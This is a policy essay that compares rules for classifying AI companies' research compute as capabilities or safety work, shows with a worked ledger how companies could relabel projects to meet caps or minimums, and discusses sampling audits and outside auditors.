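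Idle compute covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment that isn't running yet. Counting it in the total lowers the capabilities share from 71% of the compute in use to 66% of all compute.

Only 4 of the 68 points that go to research in the first column are outside capabilities. That is 5.9% of research, close to Anthropic's 6%. The division between research and customers is also broadly similar to Anthropic's, though the invented company's share for customers is lower, at 19%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

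In the example, capabilities compute falls by 46 points, of which 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to non-capabilities research. Most of the freed compute goes to running existing models for customers, which brings in revenue and makes the plan easier for a company to accept.

### RLHF, interpretability and evaluations

The next table applies Dean and Larsen's definition and the test for narrowness to some typical jobs. The less obvious cases are open to argument.

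| Job | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpful and honest answers | Capabilities | It trains a more useful model |
| Training a finished model only to refuse weapons requests | Narrow safety, if other abilities don't improve | It changes one kind of behaviour |
| Looking for signs of deception inside a finished model | Narrow safety | It changes no model |
| Using internal features as a training reward | Capabilities | It improves the model's answers |
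| Testing a finished model for help with biological weapons | Narrow safety | It informs a decision about release |
| Running the same test to choose training data | Capabilities | It is an experiment to improve data |

RLHF is the easiest of the three to classify. Dean and Larsen list training more capable models among the central cases, and the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning fall under internal use in support of that training. A company could try to exempt its refusal training by moving it into a separate run. But developers often train for refusals, honesty and coding together, and an auditor who found them in one run would count the whole run.

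How interpretability work is classified depends on how the company uses it. Goodfire could cite its model's steady benchmark scores as evidence that its hallucination project had minimal side effects. But under the "any positive capabilities effects" standard, the training run counts as capabilities work, as would the "I don't know" project.

Dean and Larsen place evaluations under the internal use of models, which they divide between capabilities and safety. The work in the last two rows of the table could use identical code, data and processor time. Dean and Larsen's log partly deals with this by recording which research jobs an internal model run launches, so an auditor can see when a test automatically leads to more training. But if a researcher reads the score and starts a training run the next morning, the log may not show a link between the test and the training run.

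Suppose that 5 of the 8 units of evaluations and 4 of the 6 units of interpretability in the example ledger pass the narrow test. The misuse safeguards also pass, but RLHF doesn't.

| Rule | Capabilities | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Capabilities default with narrow exemptions | 85 | 15 |
| Capabilities default, all dual-use lines included | 94 | 6 |
| Everything is capabilities | 100 | 0 |

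Figures from the August proposal suggest how much the capabilities default might overstate the effect of mixed work. To model the minimums, the AI Futures Project assumed that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% spent on them directly. Adding the remaining 5% openly declared as capabilities research brings the total effect to 10%. A strict auditor would count all 25 points and report 30% if every safety project had a small side effect, but would report the correct 10% if a fifth of the projects caused the whole side effect. The 5% side effect is a modelling assumption, so we can't use it to determine which case is closer to real research.

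### The cost to useful safety work

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want accounting standards to reduce gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks responsibly. Counting dual-use work as capabilities by default does well at reducing gaming but is worse at avoiding that discouragement.

A company at its cap has to give up some other capabilities work for every dual-use project it runs. Suppose a unit of compute is worth 1 to the company if it serves customers, and 3 if it goes to the least valuable capabilities project that fits under the cap. A dual-use project is worth 2.5 per unit, made up of 1 in commercial value and 1.5 in safety benefit as the company values it. The company drops this project because it is worth less than the capabilities project it would replace. A narrow safety project worth 1.1 goes ahead,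 despite its smaller safety benefit, because it only has to be worth more than serving customers.

A higher cap wouldn't solve this. If a company spends 15 units on pure capabilities and 20 on dual-use safety, a regulator could set the cap at 35 to leave room for both. The company could then abandon the safety work and spend all 35 on pure capabilities.

Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company shows how large the loss could be. They don't say how much of its 64% is dual-use, so suppose it is 20 points, and that the company cuts everything in the 64% proportionally to reach 19%. Dual-use research then drops from 20 points to about 6. The report shows non-capabilities research almost tripling, from 4 points to 11, while all research with some safety benefit falls from 24 points to 17. The extra 7 points for safeguard classifiers would make up the difference in compute, but running a filter is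 a poor substitute for research into why a model misbehaves.

On the other hand, slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, and the dual-use research that the company cuts would have shortened that time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies this trade-off in an economic model where a company divides growing compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to make catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed.

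In Gan's baseline, taking compute for safety research from customers and using more of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, the chance falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting risks are assumptions, and the results depend on how Gan set up the model. If the results are roughly right, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research early. Dean and Larsen's example instead moves most of the freed compute to customers.

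Gan also finds that fixing a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless the research also advances capability. A model that treated safety and capabilities as separate would therefore leave out the hardest case.

### Replies and rival proposals

Westover and Sheffield accept that their rule will misclassify some work. They write that it is not meant as "a perfect metric" of what improves capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy for one to exist. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

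Losing some dual-use research is also partly intended. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants companies to do safety research "in ways that don't improve capabilities too much". He argues against relying on safety cases, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. He expects auditors to make unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure and approve dangerous models. The same worry applies to asking an auditor to estimate how much of an RLHF run is safety work.

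Westover suggests even tighter limits as a stopgap, such as no compute for AI research and development, or 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026. With a limit of zero, the definition would matter a lot, because a company that found a safety fault in a model couldn't retrain it if the training also made the model more useful, unless the regulator allowed an exception. The 10% limit would become tighter as companies grew, falling to 3.3% of the total if their compute tripled in a year.

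Leicht objects that limits on inputs "seem fairly easy to game", though he is criticising compute limits in general. Counting dual-use work as capabilities by default partly addresses this, because a company gains nothing by adding a safety purpose to a capabilities project. It still gains if it can make the project look narrow.

The AI Futures Project raised another problem with any fixed percentage. Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, but the project would prefer to slow down later, when the risks are higher and AI systems can help more with safety research.

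Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers to restrict which models a company may use internally, for example through a deployment lag that limits AI research to models that are, say, six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, reply that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. The cap would slow progress immediately, and the lag would have more effect over the long term. They think the options are close enough that political feasibility could decide between them.

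A lag still requires a definition. The AI Futures Project says auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counts as helping with AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Westover and Sheffield face much the same choice over their exemptions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that don't depend on the purpose of research, so nobody would have to decide whether an experiment was about safety. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But a limit on pretraining loss alone would leave RLHF and reinforcement learning on coding problems unrestricted.

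IFP, a US think tank, would reverse the burden of proof. It would list the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere once they cross one. Research not on the list would be unrestricted. This would restrict dual-use safety research much less, but it would also give companies a reason to describe risky research as something not on the list, which is what Westover and Sheffield wanted to prevent.

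### Why a good cap can be a bad measure

Counting dual-use work as capabilities by default makes nearly all the errors on that work go in one direction. An official enforcing a cap can tolerate large errors as long as they are on the cautious side, but someone estimating how much a company does for safety needs errors that roughly cancel out.

The capabilities default can change which of two companies has the higher safety share. Suppose company A spends 10 units on narrow safety work, 5 on dual-use research and 85 on pure capabilities, while company B spends 5, 30 and 65. Under the capabilities default, A's safety share is 10% and B's is 5%. If half of all dual-use research counts as safety, A's share is 12.5% and B's is 20%. The lower figure might be right for B if its dual-use research does little for safety, but under the capabilities default B's share is 5% no matter how much that research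 helps.

The proposal can also make a company's reported safety share fall while its models become safer. This might happen if the company found a better way to make models honest during ordinary training and stopped using a separate system to correct their answers afterwards.

The exempt category isn't an accurate count of safety work either. Dean and Larsen describe their non-capabilities research as safety research, but Westover and Sheffield also exempt narrow product development. If a company used Westover and Sheffield's exemptions to fill in Dean and Larsen's report, it would list the hospital's record format, which has no safety purpose, on the same line as the search for deception. It would also leave safety work with useful side effects off that line.

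None of this matters much to a regulator who only wants to know whether capabilities compute is below 15%. But Anthropic presents its compute figures as a way for the public to see inside AI companies, and readers of a published report will probably treat any compute not counted as capabilities as the company's safety effort.

Dean and Larsen could reduce the confusion by splitting their largest category in two. With the invented 20 points of dual-use research, the first report would list 44% for capabilities alone and 20% for mixed research, and the cap would apply to both. Auditors would have the extra work of checking whether each job also serves safety. A company could still exaggerate its mixed research to look better, but that wouldn't give it more room under the cap.

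## Which rules resist relabelling

The research in the example ledger never changes, so any change in the safety share comes from the counting rule or from how the company describes its work. The ledger has 6 units of misuse safeguards and three dual-use lines: RLHF (20 units, with 40% of staff time logged as safety), evaluations (8 units, 60%) and interpretability (6 units, 75%).

For attribution by observed effect, suppose a review two years later estimates the safety effect at 10% for RLHF, 50% for evaluations and 90% for interpretability.

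| Rule | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Time share | 6 + 8 + 4.8 + 4.5 | 23.3% |
| Primary purpose | 6 + 8 + 6 | 20% |
| Fixed 40% of mixed work | 6 + 0.4 × 34 | 19.6% |
| Observed effect | 6 + 2 + 4 + 5.4 | 17.4% |
| Fixed 25% of mixed work | 6 + 0.25 × 34 | 14.5% |
| Capabilities default | 6 | 6% |
| Mixed category | 6 safety, 34 mixed, 60 capabilities | 6% to 40% |

The 6% figure holds only if no dual-use job is classified as narrow. Adding the 9 units of exempt evaluations and interpretability from the earlier example raises it to 15%.

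The company would meet a 20% minimum by time share, meet it exactly by primary purpose, and miss it by 0.4 percentage points if a fixed 40% of mixed work counted. The fixed fraction would have to be 51% to match the timesheets and 34% to match the later review.

### Changing one timesheet

Now the company claims that RLHF staff spent 51% of their time on safety instead of 40%. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means reclassifying 4.4 hours as safety work. The time-share figure rises from 23.3% to 25.5%. The primary-purpose figure rises from 20% to 40%, because all 20 units of RLHF now count as safety. The other rules don't use timesheets, so their results stay the same.

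The primary-purpose rule handles ordinary errors better, as long as they don't push a line of research past 50%. If staff on all three lines overstated their safety hours by 45% and got their capabilities hours right, the time share would rise to 26.2%. RLHF would reach 49.2% safety time, still under half, so the primary-purpose figure would stay at 20%.

But a company can also double its primary-purpose figure without changing any timesheets. The three dual-use lines contain 17.3 units of logged safety time out of 34, or 50.9%, so if the company merges them into one "alignment programme", safety is the main purpose, all 34 units count, and the share is 40%. The company could instead split the RLHF line, putting all 8 units of its safety time into a project of 15 units and leaving the other 5 units as a separate capabilities project, and report 35%.

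Merging and splitting projects don't change a time share, because the hours add up to the same total however the company groups them. Under the primary-purpose rule, a company that can regroup its work freely can report almost double its time share, or just under 46.6% here. A regulator using this rule would have to define a project in advance, for example as whatever management approved as one budget item.

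### Weak points of the other rules

Exaggerating hours doesn't affect a fixed fraction, but a company can still relabel work in two ways. If it adds a safety goal to 10 units of pretraining and calls them mixed, its safety share rises by 2.5 points when 25% of mixed work counts and by 4 points when 40% does. It could also describe 5 units of mixed RLHF as pure refusal training and count them in full, which adds 3.75 points under the 25% rule and 3 under the 40% rule. A lower fraction therefore reduces the gain from adding a safety goal to ordinary work but increases the gain from claiming that mixed work serves safety alone.

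A mixed category makes the same relabelling easier to see. Calling 10 units of pretraining mixed raises the top of the range from 40% to 50%, and calling 5 units of RLHF pure safety raises the bottom from 6% to 11%. Readers who notice that the mixed line has grown can ask why. But a range from 6% to 40% is too wide for most purposes, so somebody will probably turn it into one number. A newspaper that took the midpoint would report 23%, applying a fixed fraction of one half without saying so.

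The capabilities default ignores timesheets and stated aims, so the obvious way to relabel research under it is to claim that the work is narrow. Each unit accepted as narrow adds a full percentage point to the exempt share. If the company shows that 5 units of refusal training ran separately and improved nothing else, the share rises from 15% to 20%. An auditor can at least check whether there was a separate run and compare the model before and after it, which isn't possible for past working hours.

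Attribution by observed effect depends on the choice of metric, which moved the ledger's share from 15.3% to 35.3% in the earlier comparison of two tests. Delay also weakens the incentive to meet a minimum share when budgets grow quickly. Suppose the company has a research budget of 100 units, reports a provisional 23.3% from its timesheets, and passes a 20% minimum. Two years later, the review finds that the figure should have been 17.4%, which leaves the company 2.6 units short. If its budget has tripled every year, it now spends 900 units, and making up the shortfall costs only 0.3% of that. To keep the original incentive, a regulator would have to restate the shortfall as a percentage and charge 2.6% of the current budget, about 23 units.

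Shrinking the research total raises the safety share under every rule that gives a percentage. If the company reclassified 10 units of pretraining as product engineering, its research budget would fall from 100 units to 90. The safety share would then rise to 25.9% under the time share rule, to 16.1% under the fixed 25% rule, and from 6% to 6.7% under the capabilities default.

### A minimum for safety

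The AI Futures Project and a November 2026 forum post both propose that companies eventually devote 25% of their compute to safety. The post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), proposes that the commitment take effect when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and that the percentage rise after that.

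The 25% comes from nuclear power. ptd estimates that at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost goes to safety, and uses the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl. ptd considers the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the most damaging AI attack so far. It cost about $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so an increase of 36 points, to 205, would mean about seven doublings and losses of roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. That range includes ptd's $700 billion figure for Chernobyl.

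ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate. The post also concedes that 25% is very little so late, given a forecast that AI will outperform top experts at about 210, and defends it as something companies might accept and later build on. The nuclear comparison has an accounting problem of its own. The water in a reactor carries away heat to generate electricity and also keeps the fuel from melting, so the percentage for safety depends on how someone divided a joint cost.

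The next table shows roughly how much relabelling the ledger company would need to reach 25%. The AI Futures Project's minimum applies to all of a company's compute, including the compute used to serve customers. The ledger leaves out customer compute, so the target looks easier to reach here than it would if that compute were counted.

| Rule | Share before | Relabelling that reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|
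| Time share | 23.3% | Claim 48.5% safety time for RLHF instead of 40% |
| Primary purpose | 20% | Claim 51% for RLHF, or merge the three dual-use lines |
| Fixed 40% of mixed work | 19.6% | Call 9 mixed units safety-only |
| Observed effect | 17.4% | Raise the measured safety effect of RLHF from 10% to 48% |
| Capabilities default with exemptions | 15% | Pass another 10 units as narrow |
| Fixed 25% of mixed work | 14.5% | Call 14 mixed units safety-only |

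The company could also comply honestly, by adding research that serves only safety. It would need about 2.3 new units under a time share and 13.3, nearly six times as much, under the capabilities default with exemptions. The stricter rule therefore requires more new safety research from a company that complies honestly, but it also increases the incentive to cheat. Two governments with the same 25% minimum could require very different amounts of work if they used different rules for dividing research.

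A low minimum removes most of the incentive to relabel. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5% and recommends pilots at 5% to 20%. The ledger company meets 5% under every rule, even with no exemptions, so it would gain nothing by relabelling, but the minimum would also give it no reason to do more safety research. Starting low is meant to test the procedure before much depends on it.

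The procedure here is publication, and exceptions are its weak point. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more material case by case, and a company would most want to withhold whatever helps it build better models. The group's answer is to give auditors full records and tell them to make sure any capabilities progress is published.

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This uses observed effects to set next year's target instead of this year's share, which seems a better use of them because a late or rough estimate does less damage there. But if large spillovers lowered the minimum, a company could reduce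 its obligation by choosing safety projects that also improved its models.

### A maximum for capabilities

Under a 25% minimum for safety research, a company that has reached the minimum gains nothing by labelling more units as safety. Under a cap on capabilities research, each unit the company moves out of the capabilities category lets it run another unit of capabilities research, so it has a reason to relabel for as long as more research is worth having.

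A company can also meet a cap by moving compute to customers, without doing any safety research, so a government that wanted a particular amount of safety research would need to set a minimum as well.

When a company faces both a cap on capabilities work and a minimum for safety work, it gains nothing by adding a safety goal to ordinary research if mixed work counts toward the cap but not toward the minimum. If the cap covers only the ledger's 60 units of pure capabilities work, the company can add a safety goal to 10 of them, call them mixed, and report 50. If the cap also covers mixed work, the total stays at 94 after the same change. Relabelling capabilities work as mixed also does not help the company meet a minimum that counts only the safety line. With both rules in place, auditors can concentrate on claims that mixed work serves safety alone.

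The drawback is that dual-use research earns no credit under either limit, however useful it is. Counting a quarter of it as safety would restore some credit, but would also reward the company again for attaching safety goals to ordinary research. I don't see a way to credit useful work without also rewarding relabelling, since a project with a real safety benefit can look the same on a list as one with an invented benefit.

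### Fixing a share in advance

Governments would have to choose a minimum before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested how much is lost by not knowing this, using 13 versions of his economic model, which covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms the best human experts. In some versions, safety research is less productive or its results transfer poorly to stronger models, and in others some danger continues after that period.

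For each version, Gan found the best constant split of compute. He then looked for a single split whose probability of catastrophe was not much higher than the best split's in any version. In the main case, this split gave safety 14.5% of all compute.

In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the loss from committing early was at most 0.28 percentage points. When Gan varied other assumptions, such as the length of the period, the loss never exceeded 1.13 points.

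Three versions include a spillover, in which a unit of safety compute advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research, the ratio the AI Futures Project assumed. In two of the three, committing early was worse by about 4.5 to 5.9 points at the main limit on lost services. In the third, which combines spillover with weak safety research, committing early did little harm because almost nothing would have helped.

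With the 14.5% share, the spillover raises the modelled probability of catastrophe only from 58.05% to 58.68%, which doesn't show that spillovers make safety research dangerous. Most of the loss comes from missing the chance to require more safety research. When that research also speeds up capability, customers get better models sooner and lose less service overall, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could require more. Knowing about it in advance would cut the worst loss from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing only whether safety research was weak would not reduce it.

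Gan assumes that the regulator sees the true allocation, which relabelling would hide. His figures suggest that relabelling matters far more than choosing a slightly wrong share. The model starts with 5% of compute in safety and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising safety to 14.5% by taking compute from customers cuts the risk to about 58%. If a company only relabelled some of its capabilities research to report 14.5%, the risk would stay at 75%.

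### Definitions, descriptions and past figures

The easiest protection against relabelling is to fix the definitions before the reporting year begins. They should cover what the total includes, what counts as a project and any metrics, because redefining any of these can change the ledger's result even if the research stays the same. But fixed definitions go out of date. For example, a rule that counted all reinforcement learning as safety would have become outdated.

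Companies therefore need to be able to change definitions without hiding the effect of the change. They can do this by recalculating earlier years under the new definition and publishing both series. Suppose the ledger company moves 3 units from pretraining to interpretability in its second year, and also starts counting 51% of RLHF as safety. Its time share rises from 23.3% to 27.8%, which looks like a large improvement. Restating the first year under the new definition gives 25.5%. About half of the 4.5-point increase therefore came from the move to interpretability, and the rest came from counting RLHF differently.

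Restatement requires the records behind the old figures. If a company kept only its yearly totals, neither it nor an outsider could recalculate them. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would be enough to reclassify an earlier year's jobs.

Published project descriptions let outsiders judge the labels, as they did with climate aid. AI companies have more to keep secret than aid donors, so they are unlikely to publish a full list, and a sample is more realistic.

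### Drawing thirty projects

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks or so, describing about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. An auditor or a program would choose the projects at random, in proportion to their compute, for example by picking a random processor-hour and looking up the project that used it. A project that used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute then has a 10% chance of being chosen at each draw, and a tiny experiment is rarely chosen. Choosing projects with equal probability would be worse, because a company could hide one large training run among hundreds of small studies.

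If capabilities work makes up a fraction q of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

| Mislabelled part of the category | 30 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

So thirty draws will usually expose a company that has mislabelled a tenth of the category, but will usually miss one that has mislabelled a hundredth. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities research uses 11% of all compute after the reallocation. If a tenth of that were mislabelled, correcting the labels would raise capabilities compute from 20% to about 21%.

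Frequent reports help detect persistent mislabelling. If 2% of the category is mislabelled in every report, and each report is checked with 30 fresh draws, the chance of finding no error in six consecutive reports is only 2.6%. If a company mislabels a single large run for two weeks, there is only one chance to detect it, although a run large enough to matter would probably make up much of the category in those weeks and so be easier to catch.

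These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every mislabelled project they review. If they recognise only a fraction r, the chance of finding none is (1 − qr)ⁿ. With a tenth of the category mislabelled and a reviewer who recognises half of the cases, that chance is 21%, the same as if 5% were mislabelled and the reviewer were perfect. For dual-use work, r could be low because the company writes the descriptions, and it may describe making a model more honest without mentioning that the training also improved the model's coding.

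The sample is also drawn only from the safety projects, so it can reveal capabilities work among them but not safety work in the capabilities category. That is adequate for a cap, but an accurate estimate of the safety share would require sampling both categories.

Thirty projects are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the reviewer finds 3 mislabelled projects, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. If the reviewer finds none, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

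Dean and Larsen argue that their basic reporting procedure wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. This figure is a judgement about how well the proposed system would withstand a list of possible attacks. It isn't a measured error rate, and it isn't based on the sample of 30.

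The size of the possible error also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities could be using 21%. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the company could be using 15.9%. A regulator might tolerate the smaller error under a 15% cap, but the larger one would make the cap much weaker than it looked.

### Outside auditors

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though to monitor model safety rather than to check how research is classified. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

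The auditors will assess the companies' safety controls. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out, so it doesn't require them to check what share of compute goes to safety. Gan adds that companies don't yet keep the accounts such a check would need. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its compute as a single pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels.

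*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a broader job for auditors, including verifying developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information. A published safety share would be one such claim. The paper proposes four assurance levels, from a system audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. An audit at the lowest level could probably check a one-week figure like Anthropic's. A cap would need a level much nearer the highest, since a company could otherwise comply during the audit and relabel research for the rest of the year. The paper also finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries.

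As with Anthropic's 6% figure, an auditor would need to label a sample of jobs without seeing the company's labels. Lifland warns that an auditor can be misled into accepting a false allocation even when the compute is fully visible. Staff who know why a team changed its timesheets would be valuable witnesses. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might suffice to verify how much compute serves customers, provided the government imposed harsh penalties.

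AI auditors could make a larger audit possible without exposing many secrets. The AI Futures Project notes that a company can shut down an AI auditor and erase its memory afterwards. The auditor could read every job in the logs and report only the labels, which would remove the risk of an unlucky sample. It would still have to recognise mislabelled jobs. People would also have to check some of its decisions, preferably using a model that the audited company hadn't built.

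### Choosing a rule

The last table compares the rules on the ledger, where one unit equals one percentage point. The jump is the effect of a single relabelling when the research itself stays the same.

| Rule | Information needed | Size of jump | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time share | Timesheets for every dual-use project | 0.2 points for each percentage point of RLHF time | Nobody can verify how staff split joint work | Salaries, and trends within one company |
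| Fixed fraction (25%) | A list of mixed projects | 0.25 points per unit newly called mixed, 0.75 per mixed unit called safety-only | Companies can add safety goals to ordinary work | A minimum that gives dual-use work some credit |
| Mixed category | A list of mixed projects | 1 point per unit, at one end of the range | It gives no single figure | Public reports |
| Primary purpose | Stated aims and a fixed definition of a project | 20 points when RLHF passes half | Companies can merge or split projects | Small projects with one clear aim |
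| Observed effect | Test results with and without the work | Up to 20 points between two metrics | Results come late and depend on the metric | Reviewing past research and setting later targets |
| Capabilities default | Job logs and proof of narrowness | 1 point per unit that passes as narrow | Useful dual-use research gets no credit | A cap on capabilities |
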